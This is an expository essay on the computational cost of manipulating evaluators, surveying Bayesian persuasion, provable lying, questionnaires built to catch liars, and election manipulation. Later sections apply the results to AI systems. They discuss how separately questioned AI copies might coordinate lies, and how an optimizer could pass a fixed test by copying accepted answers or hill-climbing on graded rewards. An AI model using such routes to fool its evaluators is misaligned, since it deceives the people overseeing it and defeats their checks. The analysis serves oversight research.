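If the actions' payoffs are independent and identically distributed, as with the stocks, computing an optimal scheme takes only polynomial time. Because the actions are interchangeable, some optimal scheme treats them all alike. Finding it only requires working out what the investor should believe about the recommended stock and about each of the others. Known auction algorithms can do this if the recommendation is treated as the item for sale.

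This case also has a much simpler scheme, in which the adviser looks at each of the *n* stocks separately and marks it "high" with an overall probability of 1/*n*. A small linear program sets the marking rate for each type of stock. The investor picks a marked stock if there is one. The chance that at least one stock is marked is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is always more than (*e* − 1)/*e*, or about 63 percent. If no payoff is negative, the adviser gets at least that share of the best possible result. Separate advisers could also each handle one stock without talking to one another.

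If the payoffs are independent but follow a different distribution for each action, computing the sender's best expected payoff is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P"). #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as how many ways a map can be colored with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and so at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Dughmi and Xu's proof starts from the problem of computing the average absolute value of the sum of a list of numbers when each number's sign is chosen at random.

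This result does not rule out computationally efficient manipulation. It concerns computing the value of the best scheme, but a sender facing one evaluator in one state needs only the right message for that state. Dughmi and Xu left open whether a sender could generate each message when needed without computing that value.

The last case allows any relationship between the payoffs, and the sender learns about the prior only by drawing sample states from it. He can draw a large sample, mix the true state into it, solve the linear program as if the sample contained every possible state, and send the message that the solution prescribes for the true state. For any *ε* above zero, this takes time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/*ε*. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the sender's payoff is within *ε* of the best possible, and the evaluator loses at most *ε* by following the advice. The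 method can still be slow, because for ten actions and an *ε* of 0.1 the sample size in the proof exceeds a billion states, though smaller samples may work well in practice.

The method gives up a little optimality and a little persuasiveness, and Dughmi and Xu prove that a sender who learns from samples can't avoid this. For example, whether a cheap lottery ticket is worth its price can depend on a jackpot so rare that no reasonable sample of tickets includes a winner. A seller who promises never to give even slightly bad advice can't safely recommend the ticket, so he may lose every sale. He can recommend it if he accepts that buyers may lose a few cents, and real evaluators seldom notice losses that small.

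### Limited messages, hard evidence and several evaluators

The sender may have fewer messages than the evaluator has actions, for instance because the evaluator reads only a short summary. With an arbitrary prior, guaranteeing the sender any fixed fraction of the best payoff is then NP-hard. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) builds hard cases in which the sender knows which of many overlapping groups is the secret one. He has to tell the evaluator enough that she can name a member of that group. If he tells her so much that she prefers to name the whole group, he earns nothing.

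Less contrived cases are easier. In *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) give polynomial-time methods that are optimal for many priors under which the actions are interchangeable. For a class of independent but different actions, they guarantee at least 37.5 percent of the optimum with two messages. They also show that a sender with *k* messages for *n* interchangeable actions keeps at least *k*/*n* of the payoff he would get without a limit on messages, so a retailer with ten interchangeable products and two possible messages keeps at least a fifth.

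When a sender must rely on hard evidence, the true state limits which messages she can send. A job candidate, for example, can withhold a diploma but can't forge one. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a sender much more than 1/*n* of the optimum when there are *n* states. This is about as strong as a hardness result can be. But if some message is available in every state, the same problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Their example of such a message is silence, which is an option for most job candidates.

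Hoefer and colleagues also let the evaluator commit first, as the strict judge in the table would have to. She announces which evidence she will accept, and the sender then does his best against that rule. Her best rule can be as hard to compute as the sender's best attack. She can get at least half of the optimum by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better fraction.

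A sender who must persuade several people can sometimes win by revealing part of the truth when revealing all or none of it would lose. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, describe three voters and a candidate who holds one of three positions, A, B or C, with equal probability. Each voter likes a different position and dislikes the other two. If the voters learn nothing, all three vote against the candidate, and if they learn the candidate's position, two vote against. The campaign can instead truthfully announce one position that the candidate does not hold, choosing at random between the two. The voter who wanted that position votes against the candidate, but the other two now each see an even chance of getting what they want, which is enough to win their votes, so the candidate always wins two to one.

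With many voters and many possible states, the best public announcement is hard to find. Castiglioni and colleagues gave a method that comes close to the optimum in *quasi-polynomial* time, where the number of steps grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, faster than any fixed power of *n* but far slower than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. They also proved that no much faster method exists if the exponential time hypothesis holds, but according to *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI has since disproved that hypothesis. Another result they cite needs only P ≠ NP, and it rules out any polynomial-time method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum while keeping the announcement exactly persuasive. Private messages to each voter usually make the sender's problem easier.

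### Evaluators who are less than fully rational

The prosecutor's best scheme is fragile because it leaves the judge exactly undecided about 60 defendants. If she turns out to need 51 percent certainty, she acquits them all. In this example he can add a margin of safety and lose little, since a test that reaches 51 percent still wins about 59 convictions. A good margin is harder to find with more states and actions. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) studies an evaluator who may take any action nearly as good for her as the best one. Recommending an action is then no longer enough, and even with only two actions and three states it can give the sender half the payoff that richer messages would. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the best scheme in general. But fast methods exist when there are few states or few actions, and a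 quasi-polynomial method gets as close to the optimum as the sender likes.

Other recent papers model the evaluator differently. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), she has to infer the scheme instead of being told it, and the sender expects her to choose partly at random when her options are close. He therefore chooses schemes that move her beliefs away from the point of indifference, which also makes the schemes easier for her to infer. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) adds a penalty term to the evaluator's optimization problem to represent imperfect reasoning. In *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026), the evaluator reasons perfectly but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The sender can then no longer rely on the reduction to plain recommendations, but his problem is still not computationally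 hard when the input lists every state.

In *Asymmetric Rationality*, Liu and Miao (2025) limit the evaluator's memory but not her computing time, while the sender is fully rational. He chooses whether to produce another piece of evidence, but he can't forge or hide any. She keeps track of her opinion with a small number of memory states. In one example she has three: against, undecided and convinced. She starts undecided, moves up one state for each favorable piece of evidence and down one for each unfavorable piece, and stops listening once she is convinced.

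The sender can manipulate this evaluator completely by sending evidence until she is convinced. If the claim is false and 40 percent of the evidence is misleadingly favorable, he needs about six pieces on average. This takes almost no computation, and it works for the same reason that the prosecutor would like to repeat his test. Liu and Miao show that the memory rules that work best for honest evidence are fully open to this kind of manipulation. The evaluator can defend herself by making rejection final too, so that the sender can't keep sending evidence after a run of unfavorable results. They calculate that this takes exactly one memory state, so with ten states she can do as well against the manipulator as she could with nine against someone who wasn't trying to influence her. An evaluator with very limited means who is trivial to manipulate under one rule can therefore be well protected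 by a rule that is hardly more complicated.

### How much this says about the cost of manipulation

Premise 3 holds that bad outputs the evaluator would accept take less computation to find than good ones. This can be true even though the hardness theorems show that finding the best manipulation can be intractable, because a manipulator can usually settle for less than the best.

Separate reports on the parts of a product can persuade a buyer less often than a joint report. Suppose a machine has two parts, each independently good or bad with equal probability. A good part is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad part is worth -2. A seller who sees both parts can recommend the machine unless both are bad. A recommended machine is then worth exactly zero to her on average, so she buys, and he makes a sale 75 percent of the time. If separate testers report on each part without consulting each other,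 they can achieve at most 60 percent. In *Persuasion by Parts*, Jia, Wang and Xu (2026) prove that the probability of acceptance under separate reports is at least 1/36 of the square of the probability under joint reporting. This holds for any number of independent parts whose values add up, provided that the buyer has a fixed threshold. The reports can be constructed in polynomial time when the input lists the possible values. The theorem is a worst-case result, like the hardness results, and guarantees only about 1.6 percent for the machine, where 60 percent is possible.

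Simple schemes can also have strong guarantees. When the state is a single number and every value in its range is equally likely, the sender can divide the range into intervals and reveal only which interval the number is in. *No Extra Signals Needed* (2026) recounts a proof that such schemes can achieve two thirds of the optimum.

The sender also has to know what the evaluator believes and wants, and the basic model assumes that he does. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (2023), he learns this by querying an oracle that simulates her, which could be a survey or an AI model, and a polynomial-time algorithm chooses the queries. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) covers a harder case, in which the evaluator also consults sources the sender can't see and he has to learn about her from her actions alone.

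*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) appears to address premise 3 directly. Wojtowicz considers a sender who holds many true facts and wants to report a selection that raises the evaluator's belief in some claim above a threshold. Unlike the judge, this evaluator doesn't ask why the other facts are missing. Wojtowicz proves that deciding whether such a selection exists is *NP-complete*. This means the problem is NP-hard, so a persuasive selection may be hard to find, and also in NP, so a persuasive selection is easy to check once found.

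The proof has an error. It translates the problem of covering a set with pieces that don't overlap, but it checks only that no element is in all the pieces. The pieces {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} pass that check although every two of them overlap. In the cases the proof constructs, reporting every fact persuades the evaluator if any report can, so those cases are easy. The theorem is still true, because the problem of watching every street with as few cameras as possible, placed at junctions, reduces to the problem of persuading the evaluator. Each street becomes a rival explanation, and each junction becomes a fact that rules out the rivals on its streets but slightly lowers the claim's support. If a single surviving rival would defeat the claim, and the threshold leaves room for only *k* facts, then persuading the evaluator means covering every street with *k* cameras.

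That establishes hardness only in the worst case. If the threshold leaves room for twice the minimum number of facts, the quick method for placing cameras will find a persuasive selection. Wojtowicz also points out that cherry-picking is often easy. If the facts are measurements and the claim is that their average is high, the sender just reports the highest ones. More importantly, the theorem applies whether the claim is true or false. A lawyer with an innocent client faces the same search as a lawyer with a guilty one, so honest persuasion is hard in the worst case too.

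Bayesian persuasion can't settle premise 3 because nobody in the model does a task. The defendants are guilty or innocent before the prosecutor chooses anything. He can be honest about which they are, but no amount of computation will change it. The model therefore has no counterpart to *H*, the effort needed to succeed honestly, although the computation needed to find a scheme roughly corresponds to *M*, the effort needed to manipulate.

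Adding a task illustrates such a comparison. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 research proposals, 30 of which would work, and a Bayesian reader accepts any proposal with at least an even chance of working. With the prosecutor's scheme, the laboratory gets 60 accepted, because it can include one proposal that wouldn't work for each one that would. If it does more research and 40 would work, it gets 80 accepted. If none would work, no scheme can get any accepted, so manipulating this reader helps only if the laboratory has some proposals that would work.

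This reader differs from the evaluator who accepted 1 percent of bad drafts when only one draft in 1,000 was good. A Bayesian reader in that evaluator's place would work out that a draft that passes the check has only a 9 percent chance of being good, so she would accept nothing. To work this out, she would need to know how rare good drafts are and how the sender selects what she sees, and a person grading an AI system's research may not know either.

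## Inventing a false report that an evaluator will accept

In Bayesian persuasion the prosecutor chooses which tests to run but reports the results truthfully. If he could invent results, he would have more ways to win convictions, but he might need more computation to find the best one. Rubinstein (2019), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, proved that finding the best one does require more computation in one model.

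In the model, Alice and Bob play a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one wins the other loses. Their payoff table is drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. Sam sees the table and wants Alice to win as much as possible. In the honest problem, Sam announces a signaling scheme and broadcasts the message it prescribes. Alice and Bob use the message to work out the average payoff table, then play a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Sam has to find the scheme that gives Alice the highest expected payoff.

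In the lying problem, Sam announces one scheme, the *alleged scheme*, but chooses his messages with another, the *real scheme*. Alice and Bob interpret each message as if it came from the alleged scheme. In Rubinstein's example, Alice wants to sell Bob a used car, and Sam is a mechanic who promises to report any problem he finds in a one-hour inspection. Bob doesn't know that Sam favors Alice and will call the car excellent whatever its condition.

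Rubinstein's theorem about honesty assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is that 3-SAT takes exponential time. It shows that, for some fixed error *ε*, finding an honest scheme within *ε* of the best requires quasi-polynomial time, roughly *N*<sup>log *N*</sup> for a table with *N* rows. An earlier algorithm by Cheng and colleagues takes about that long, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

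A map-coloring example shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a map has 10,000 countries, divided into 100 groups of 100, and each country must get one of three colors. Alice and Bob each choose a group and color it, and Sam can help by broadcasting a coloring of the whole map. If the groups are random, two of them usually share a few borders, so when the map has no good coloring, the players' choices clash often enough to lower Alice's payoff. The payoff table needs a row for every coloring of a group, or about *N* = 3<sup>100</sup> rows. Trying every coloring of the whole map takes 3<sup>10,000</sup> steps, which is *N*<sup>100</sup>, and 100 is the base-3 logarithm of *N*. Rubinstein uses a more general kind of puzzle and a more elaborate game, but the arithmetic is the same.

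The theorem still holds conditionally, but it no longer establishes the lower bound because OpenAI has since disproved the hypothesis, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* recounts. Bhaskar and colleagues had reached a similar bound by assuming instead that it is hard to find a large group of mutual friends hidden in a random network. Rubinstein also proved, without the hypothesis, that getting within a certain constant factor of the best honest scheme is NP-hard.

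The theorem about lying doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. When Alice's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finding a dishonest scheme within 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of the best is NP-hard. This margin is so wide that with *n* = 20, it covers all but about a millionth of the range of possible payoffs.

### Why a good lie can be hard to find

In the games Rubinstein builds for the proof, Bob has one safe option and *n* risky ones. With probability 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the game is a trap in which Alice gets 1 if Bob takes any risky option and 0 if he takes the safe one. In the rare remaining cases, a risky option can be slightly better for Bob than the safe one, but only if Sam gives him a good enough hint, which contains the solution to an NP-hard puzzle.

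Sam's best lie is to promise to send the hint only in the rare cases, and then send it every time. Bob thinks he is in a rare case, takes a risky option, and almost always falls into the trap. But Sam can't make this promise convincing without solving the puzzle, because Bob would ignore a useless hint. If the puzzle has no solution, Bob takes the safe option whatever Sam says.

Even so, Sam can earn whatever he can earn honestly in the lying problem with the same computation, because he is allowed to make the real scheme the same as the alleged one. Lying is "harder" only in the sense that Sam has to come close to a better optimum. In the games from the proof, Bob can always protect himself from an honest Sam by taking the safe option, so no honest scheme earns Alice more than 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Sam can therefore get within 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of the honest optimum by saying nothing, which takes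 no computation. The best lie in these games earns Alice almost 1.

The theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can always find a lie noticeably better than honesty, let alone the best lie, even in games where an excellent lie exists. But this is a worst-case result about games with a built-in puzzle. The used-car game has no puzzle, and Rubinstein points out that the mechanic's best strategy there is very simple. It also saves him work, because an honest report takes an hour's inspection and "excellent condition" takes none. The theorem leaves out this saving, since Sam sees the true state without doing any work.

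Both players also have to believe Sam, which Rubinstein lists as a weakness of the model. He expects that they would eventually stop believing Sam if the game were repeated forever, and he suggests studying players who know something about past games, such as how often each signal appeared. Suppose Bob knows that 40 percent of cars have a fault an inspection would find. An honest mechanic would then have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of giving 20 clean reports in a row. Sam can avoid suspicion by reporting faults in 40 percent of cars, choosing which ones to suit the sellers he likes, and this still takes less work than inspecting them. To catch him, Bob would have to check some of the reports against the cars.

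In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2019) found a similar contrast for a deceiver who only hides facts from an unsuspecting observer. If what the observer is predicting can depend on the facts in any way, finding even a rough approximation to the best choice of facts to hide is NP-hard, but if the dependence is linear, a polynomial-time method finds the best choice.

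### Keeping a false story consistent

A liar often needs a consistent story. According to Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Kamien and Zemel made this point in 1990 by reinterpreting Cook's theorem that satisfying logical formulas is NP-complete. Each variable stands for a detail of an alibi, such as whether the suspect took the bus, and each clause stands for a constraint that the investigator will apply. A false alibi survives questioning only if it satisfies every clause, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method finds such an alibi in every case. A truthful witness only has to remember the facts, which are already consistent with each other.

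Inventing a false report takes more computation than reporting honestly in the worst case, but a liar can often avoid searching for a consistent story. For example, a suspect can describe what he really did the evening before and change only the date. The details fit together because they all happened. To catch him, the investigator has to check the story against something specific to the claimed date, such as a bus strike.

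A liar also has to remember what he said. Jehiel (2019), in *Communication with Forgetful Liars*, models a suspect who answers the same question twice. He remembers his first answer if it was true, but if he lied, he forgets which lie he told and judges how likely each one is by how common it is among the lies people in his position tell.

Suppose an investigator interviews a suspect twice. His degree of innocence is 0, 0.6 or 1, with equal probability, and he wants her estimate of it to be as high as possible. In one equilibrium, suspects at 0 claim to be at 1 and everyone else tells the truth. The investigator knows this, so when a suspect claims 1, she estimates 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. A suspect at 0 would do better to claim 0.6 in both interviews. But he can safely repeat only the usual lie, because by the second interview he will have forgotten his first claim and will assume it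 was 1. If he had claimed 0.6, he would now say 1 and contradict himself.

Jehiel proves that when everyone wants the highest possible estimate, in every equilibrium without randomization only suspects with low values lie, and all liars make the same false claim. With many closely spaced values, few suspects lie and the investigator learns almost everything. For example, with 101 equally likely values from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which only the suspects with the lowest 13 values lie. They all claim to be at 1, so the investigator's estimate for anyone who claims 1 is about 0.13, even for the suspect whose value really is 1.

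Two copies of an AI system questioned separately are in much the same position as this suspect, unless they can share notes. But each copy may be able to work out what lie the other would tell about these particular facts. Jehiel considers this possibility for a liar who knows how his own lies depend on the truth, for instance because he has played many times. The game then has many more equilibria, and in some of them the investigator learns far less, even with closely spaced values. The investigator's protection therefore depends on the liar being bad at predicting his own lies.

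### Liars who start from the truth

In a 2012 model by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, an evaluator designs her questions around the limits of the liar's reasoning. She publishes rules of the form "if your answers to these questions are such and such, your answer to that question must be so". She can't check any answer, but she accepts only a set of answers that satisfies every rule.

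An applicant first checks whether his true answers satisfy the rules. If they don't, he finds a rule they break, changes the answer that rule requires him to change, and checks again. If the new answers fail too, he goes back to his true answers and tries another broken rule. If he runs out of broken rules, he answers truthfully.

The wording of the rules can determine whether this liar passes. Suppose an employer wants people who have the same attitude, either positive or negative, to three scenarios. She could write, "Your second and third answers must match your first." Everyone would pass, because inconsistent applicants could see from the rule exactly which answers to change. Or she could arrange the scenarios in a circle, with the first following the third, and write, "If your answers to two neighboring scenarios differ, your answer to the next one must match the later of the two."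 As with the first rule, only all-positive or all-negative answers satisfy this one, but now no inconsistent applicant would pass.

Suppose an applicant's true attitudes are + − −. His third and first answers differ, so under the rule he should change the second to match the first, which gives + + −. Those answers also break the rule, and he can find no others by applying the rule to his true attitudes. If he kept applying it to each new set of answers, he would get − + −, then − + +, − − +, + − + and + − − again. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

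They prove exactly when an evaluator can keep out every undeserving applicant without making any deserving one lie. Call two sets of answers neighbors if they differ in one answer. The undeserving sets then form connected clusters, and the evaluator can succeed if and only if every cluster contains a loop. With at least three questions, this condition always holds if there are fewer acceptable sets of answers than questions.

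Without a loop, the evaluator may still succeed if she lets some deserving applicants lie. Ariel Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes a program director who wants applicants with consistent preferences among three options, so that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers are inconsistent, and they differ in every answer, so they can't form a loop. The director adds odd rules that reject everyone who ranks *b* in the middle. A deserving applicant who ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third has to lie by swapping *b* and *c* to get in, and he can see how from the rules. The rules lead an applicant with circular preferences to a ranking with *b* in the middle, so he fails.

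Glazer and Rubinstein tested the procedure online with people who had taken a course in game theory. The subjects first said whether they went to bed before midnight, which of two cakes they preferred, and whether their birthday fell on an odd or even day. They then saw six rules and answered the same questions again, imagining that they badly wanted to qualify for a lottery and that nobody could check their answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied all the rules.

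| True answers | Subjects | Gave qualifying answers | Median time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Fail, but the rules lead to qualifying answers | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Fail, and the rules lead to other failing answers | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

Random answers would have qualified 25 percent of the time. In two more experiments with different rules, the groups' success rates ranked in the same order. Manipulation was harder than honesty in these experiments. A successful lie took the last group about two and a half times as long as success took people who could simply tell the truth. Some subjects may have been unwilling to lie rather than unable, since 34 percent of the last group just repeated their true answers. The difficulty is also specific to people, since a short program could check all eight sets of answers against the six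 rules in well under a second.

### Questionnaires for liars who look for patterns

In Glazer and Rubinstein's *Complex Questionnaires* (2014), the evaluator keeps her rule secret. An applicant's *profile* is the set of facts about him. The evaluator wants to accept *n* of the possible profiles but can't check which one an applicant has. Her *questionnaire* is a list of yes-or-no questions about the profile. She accepts a set of answers if and only if an honest applicant with an acceptable profile would give it, so she always judges honest applicants correctly.

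A liar ignores his own profile and looks for regularities in the accepted answers. A liar of *rank d* notices every regularity in which the answers to at most *d* questions determine the answer to another. At rank 0 he notices only questions that all accepted applicants answer the same way. At rank 1 he also notices patterns like "every accepted applicant who said no to the first question said yes to the third". He then chooses at random from all the sets of answers that fit these regularities. His *success probability* is the number of accepted sets divided by the number of sets he chooses from.

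Suppose the evaluator wants scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. Four profiles are acceptable, one with all three interests and three with exactly two. If she asks about each field directly, a rank-1 liar notices that every accepted person who said no to one field said yes to the other two. Only the four accepted sets of answers fit this pattern, so he always passes by following it.

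She could instead ask whether the applicant knows three books: *Sex and Reason*, by a scholar of law and economics, *The Book Club Murder*, by a scholar of law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?*, co-written by an economic historian. In the model, a scholar knows a book if and only if he is interested in both its fields. A scholar with all three interests says yes three times, one with two interests says yes once, and anyone else says no to all three. Among the accepted sets of answers, no single answer determines another. The rank-1 liar notices no pattern, considers all eight sets of answers, and passes half the time.

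To limit the liar's chance of passing to one third, the evaluator adds four questions, each true of only one acceptable profile. The liar notices that a yes to any of these determines all the other answers, which gives him the four accepted sets of answers. He doesn't notice that one of the four must be a yes, because he would have to consider more than one answer at a time to see that. So he also considers the eight sets with a no to all four and any combination of answers to the book questions. Only four of his twelve sets would pass.

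The same definitions give the success probabilities of liars of other ranks:

| Questions | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields, asked directly | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three books | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Four, each true of one acceptable profile | 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Three books and those four | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1 |

Adding the book questions to the other four cuts the rank-1 liar's chance of success from 80 to 33 percent. But it raises the rank-2 liar's chance to 100 percent, because the extra answers give him the clues he was missing. An evaluator who underestimates a liar by one rank can therefore help him by asking more questions.

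Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the lowest success probability an evaluator can hold a liar to depends only on the liar's rank *d* and the number *n* of acceptable profiles, not on the number of unacceptable ones. A liar whose rank is at least *n* − 1 always passes. But for any fixed rank, this probability falls toward zero doubly exponentially as *n* grows.

The second result relies on a combinatorial theorem by Kleitman and Spencer. For any fixed *d*, an evaluator can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, such that the answers to any *d* of them don't determine the answer to another. A rank-*d* liar then can't deduce any answer from *d* others, so he has to guess. There are 2<sup>|*Q*|</sup> possible sets of answers to |*Q*| questions, and at most *n* are acceptable, so his success probability is at most *n*/2<sup>|*Q*|</sup>.

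For instance, suppose there are ten acceptable profiles and the evaluator can ask 126 yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes for a different group of five of these profiles, and one particular profile is in every group. No answer determines any other, so a rank-1 liar passes about once in 10<sup>37</sup> attempts. Accepting more kinds of people makes cheating harder because more varied accepted applicants share fewer simple patterns.

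### A capable optimizer with many attempts

These bounds hold only for a liar who can't copy accepted answers. Glazer and Rubinstein compare him to someone trying to sneak into a party who has noticed that every guest in white also wears a navy emblem, but who couldn't reproduce any one guest's outfit. They acknowledge that a liar who knew the accepted answers would always pass, leaving the evaluator "helpless". An AI system may have accepted outputs in its training data, and training also reinforces its own outputs that the evaluator accepted. If the questionnaire stays the same, one accepted set of answers is enough to pass all 126 questions.

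The liar also can't work out what the questions are for. If he could, he would see that the books stand for pairs of fields, pretend to be a scholar of law and economics, and answer as that scholar would. Applicants who don't know the books can't see the purpose of indirect questions, but a language model that has read widely could easily match the books to their fields. Ariel Rubinstein writes that in the 2012 model, fully rational candidates could all game the test, and that the test works only because candidates reason imperfectly.

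The theorems also cover only one attempt. An optimizer that can try again and remember its failures will pass the seven-question test within nine attempts, because only eight of the twelve sets it considers fail. The 126-question test would still be safe from an optimizer that can only guess and learns only whether it passed, but not if the evaluator also reports how many answers agree with the nearest acceptable set. The optimizer can then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises this score. Some change always raises it until the optimizer passes, which takes at most 126 improvements with at most 126 tries for each. That is fewer than 16,000 attempts instead of 10<sup>37</sup>. Training with graded rewards gives an optimizer this kind of information.

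In *Magical Implementation*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) use the difficulty of inventing a lie as evidence of who is telling the truth. They imagine two supervisors who overheard a whisper during an exam but haven't seen the questions. One, who dislikes the student, says the whisper was "α = 3". The other, who likes him, says it was "Solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first", and the exam does contain that equation. The first supervisor could have invented his version by solving the equation he overheard, but the second could hardly have guessed the equation if he had heard only "α = 3". Glazer and Rubinstein would therefore believe the second supervisor. But they note that someone who understands this inference might gain by choosing a lie that makes the honest party look like the liar.

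An evaluator can make copying useless by asking new questions each time. A lying applicant then needs a false profile from which he can work out an answer to any question. Building one may take little effort if the questions concern only tastes and interests. It takes more if the evaluator can check the answers, just as a false proof can be hard to find when someone checks every step. If she asks what *Sex and Reason* argues in its third chapter, an applicant who has only heard of the book has to read it. After enough questions like that, he will have learned a good deal of law and economics, and pretending to know the subject will have taken about as much work as learning it.

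## Manipulating an election: worst-case and typical difficulty

In an election, the evaluator is the voting rule, which combines the voters' rankings to pick a winner. An honest voter only has to write down the preferences he already has, so *H*, the effort of honesty, is close to zero. A dishonest ballot therefore can't take less computation than an honest one, and if a useful dishonest ballot is hard to find, manipulation takes far more. A voter may still think it worth the effort, because honesty can leave him with a worse winner.

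For example, the Borda rule for three candidates gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Two voters rank B first, A second and C third, and one ranks A first, B second and C third. A fourth voter prefers A, then B, then C. If he votes honestly, A and B tie with 6 points each. If he moves B to last place, A wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 1. He can find this ballot by trying all six rankings.

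The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule can be manipulated. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, provided that at least three candidates can win and no single voter's ballot always decides the result. Under any such rule, for some set of voters' preferences, a voter who knows everyone else's ballot can get a winner he likes better by misreporting his own preferences.

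Rules that use chance can escape the theorem. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) describes one that draws two candidates at random and elects whichever of them more voters prefer. A voter can't gain by lying, because whichever pair is drawn, he does best by ranking the one he prefers higher. But with ten candidates, a candidate who would beat every rival head to head is drawn, and so wins, only one time in five.

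### Voting rules that resist computation

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate an election exist, but not that a voter can find them. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed computational hardness as a protection against manipulation. It also showed that many common voting rules lack this protection, because a simple greedy method can manipulate them quickly.

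The voter puts his favorite first, then fills each remaining place, from the top down, with any candidate who can go there without stopping the favorite from winning. If no remaining candidate can, he gives up. In the Borda example, putting B second would make B tie with A, so C goes second and B last. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 190 checks, although there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible rankings.

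The greedy method works for any rule that gives each candidate a score and elects the highest scorer, as long as ranking a candidate above more rivals never lowers her score. Under these conditions, a voter never has to undo an earlier choice. Such rules include plurality voting, in which only first places count, and the Borda rule. They also include *maximin*, which scores each candidate by her worst head-to-head result, and the *Copeland* rule, which scores each candidate by her head-to-head wins minus losses.

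Copeland scores often tie. Chess federations, which use a similar system, break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied player has beaten. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that with this tie-break, deciding whether one voter can make a given candidate win is NP-complete. The greedy method fails because helping one candidate win a contest also raises the tie-break score of everyone who has beaten her.

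Their proof encodes a version of 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula, as an election. Each variable *x* has two candidates, "*x*" and "not *x*", who are tied head to head, so the manipulator's ballot decides between them. Each clause also has a candidate, who has beaten the three candidates named in the clause and catches up with the manipulator's favorite only if all three win their undecided contests. A candidate who loses such a contest counts as "true". The favorite then wins outright exactly when every clause names at least one true candidate, so finding the right ballot means satisfying the formula.

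Few political elections use this tie-break, but many use the *single transferable vote*, or STV. Its single-winner version, called instant-runoff voting, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes her ballots to the next remaining candidate on each. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that STV is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) states that it is the only commonly used rule with this property when all votes have equal weight.

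A small example shows how manipulation works under STV. Six voters rank A first, five rank B first and A second, and four rank C first and B second. Two friends prefer A, then B, then C. If they vote honestly, A has 8 first places, B has 5 and C has 4. C drops out, her ballots go to B, and B beats A by 9 to 8. If the friends instead rank C first and A second, A and C have 6 each and B has 5. B drops out, her ballots go to A, and A beats C by 11 to 6. With many candidates, each elimination changes the next count, so a manipulator may have to work through a long chain of eliminations.

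The difficulty of manipulation depends heavily on the number of candidates. An algorithm that Conitzer and Sandholm developed with Jérôme Lang finds every candidate whom one voter could elect under STV, in time proportional to the number of voters times 1.62<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of candidates. New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary had 13 candidates, who can be ranked in 6.2 billion ways, but 1.62<sup>13</sup> is only about 530. Manipulation can be hard even with few candidates if several manipulators have votes of different weights, as shareholders do. Conitzer and Sandholm note that deciding whether such a group can elect a given candidate is NP-complete even under the Borda rule with three candidates.

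Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that their proof covered only the worst case. They would have preferred a rule that was dependably hard to abuse, like a good cipher, but thought complexity theory couldn't yet prove that a rule had this property. They also conceded that there might be shortcuts that usually work.

### The typical election

Conitzer and Sandholm found such a shortcut for one manipulator or a group. The manipulators pick any ballots and work out who would win. Then, for each other candidate, they put her first and that winner last on all their ballots and check whether the winner changes. With ten candidates, this takes at most ten vote counts.

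The method always works if two conditions hold. First, there must be exactly two candidates who could win, depending on how the manipulators vote. Second, if the manipulators can make a candidate win, then ranking her first and another candidate last must not make the other one win. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that most manipulable elections should meet both conditions, because three-way near-ties are much rarer than two-way ones and, under a sensible rule, ranking a candidate higher helps her.

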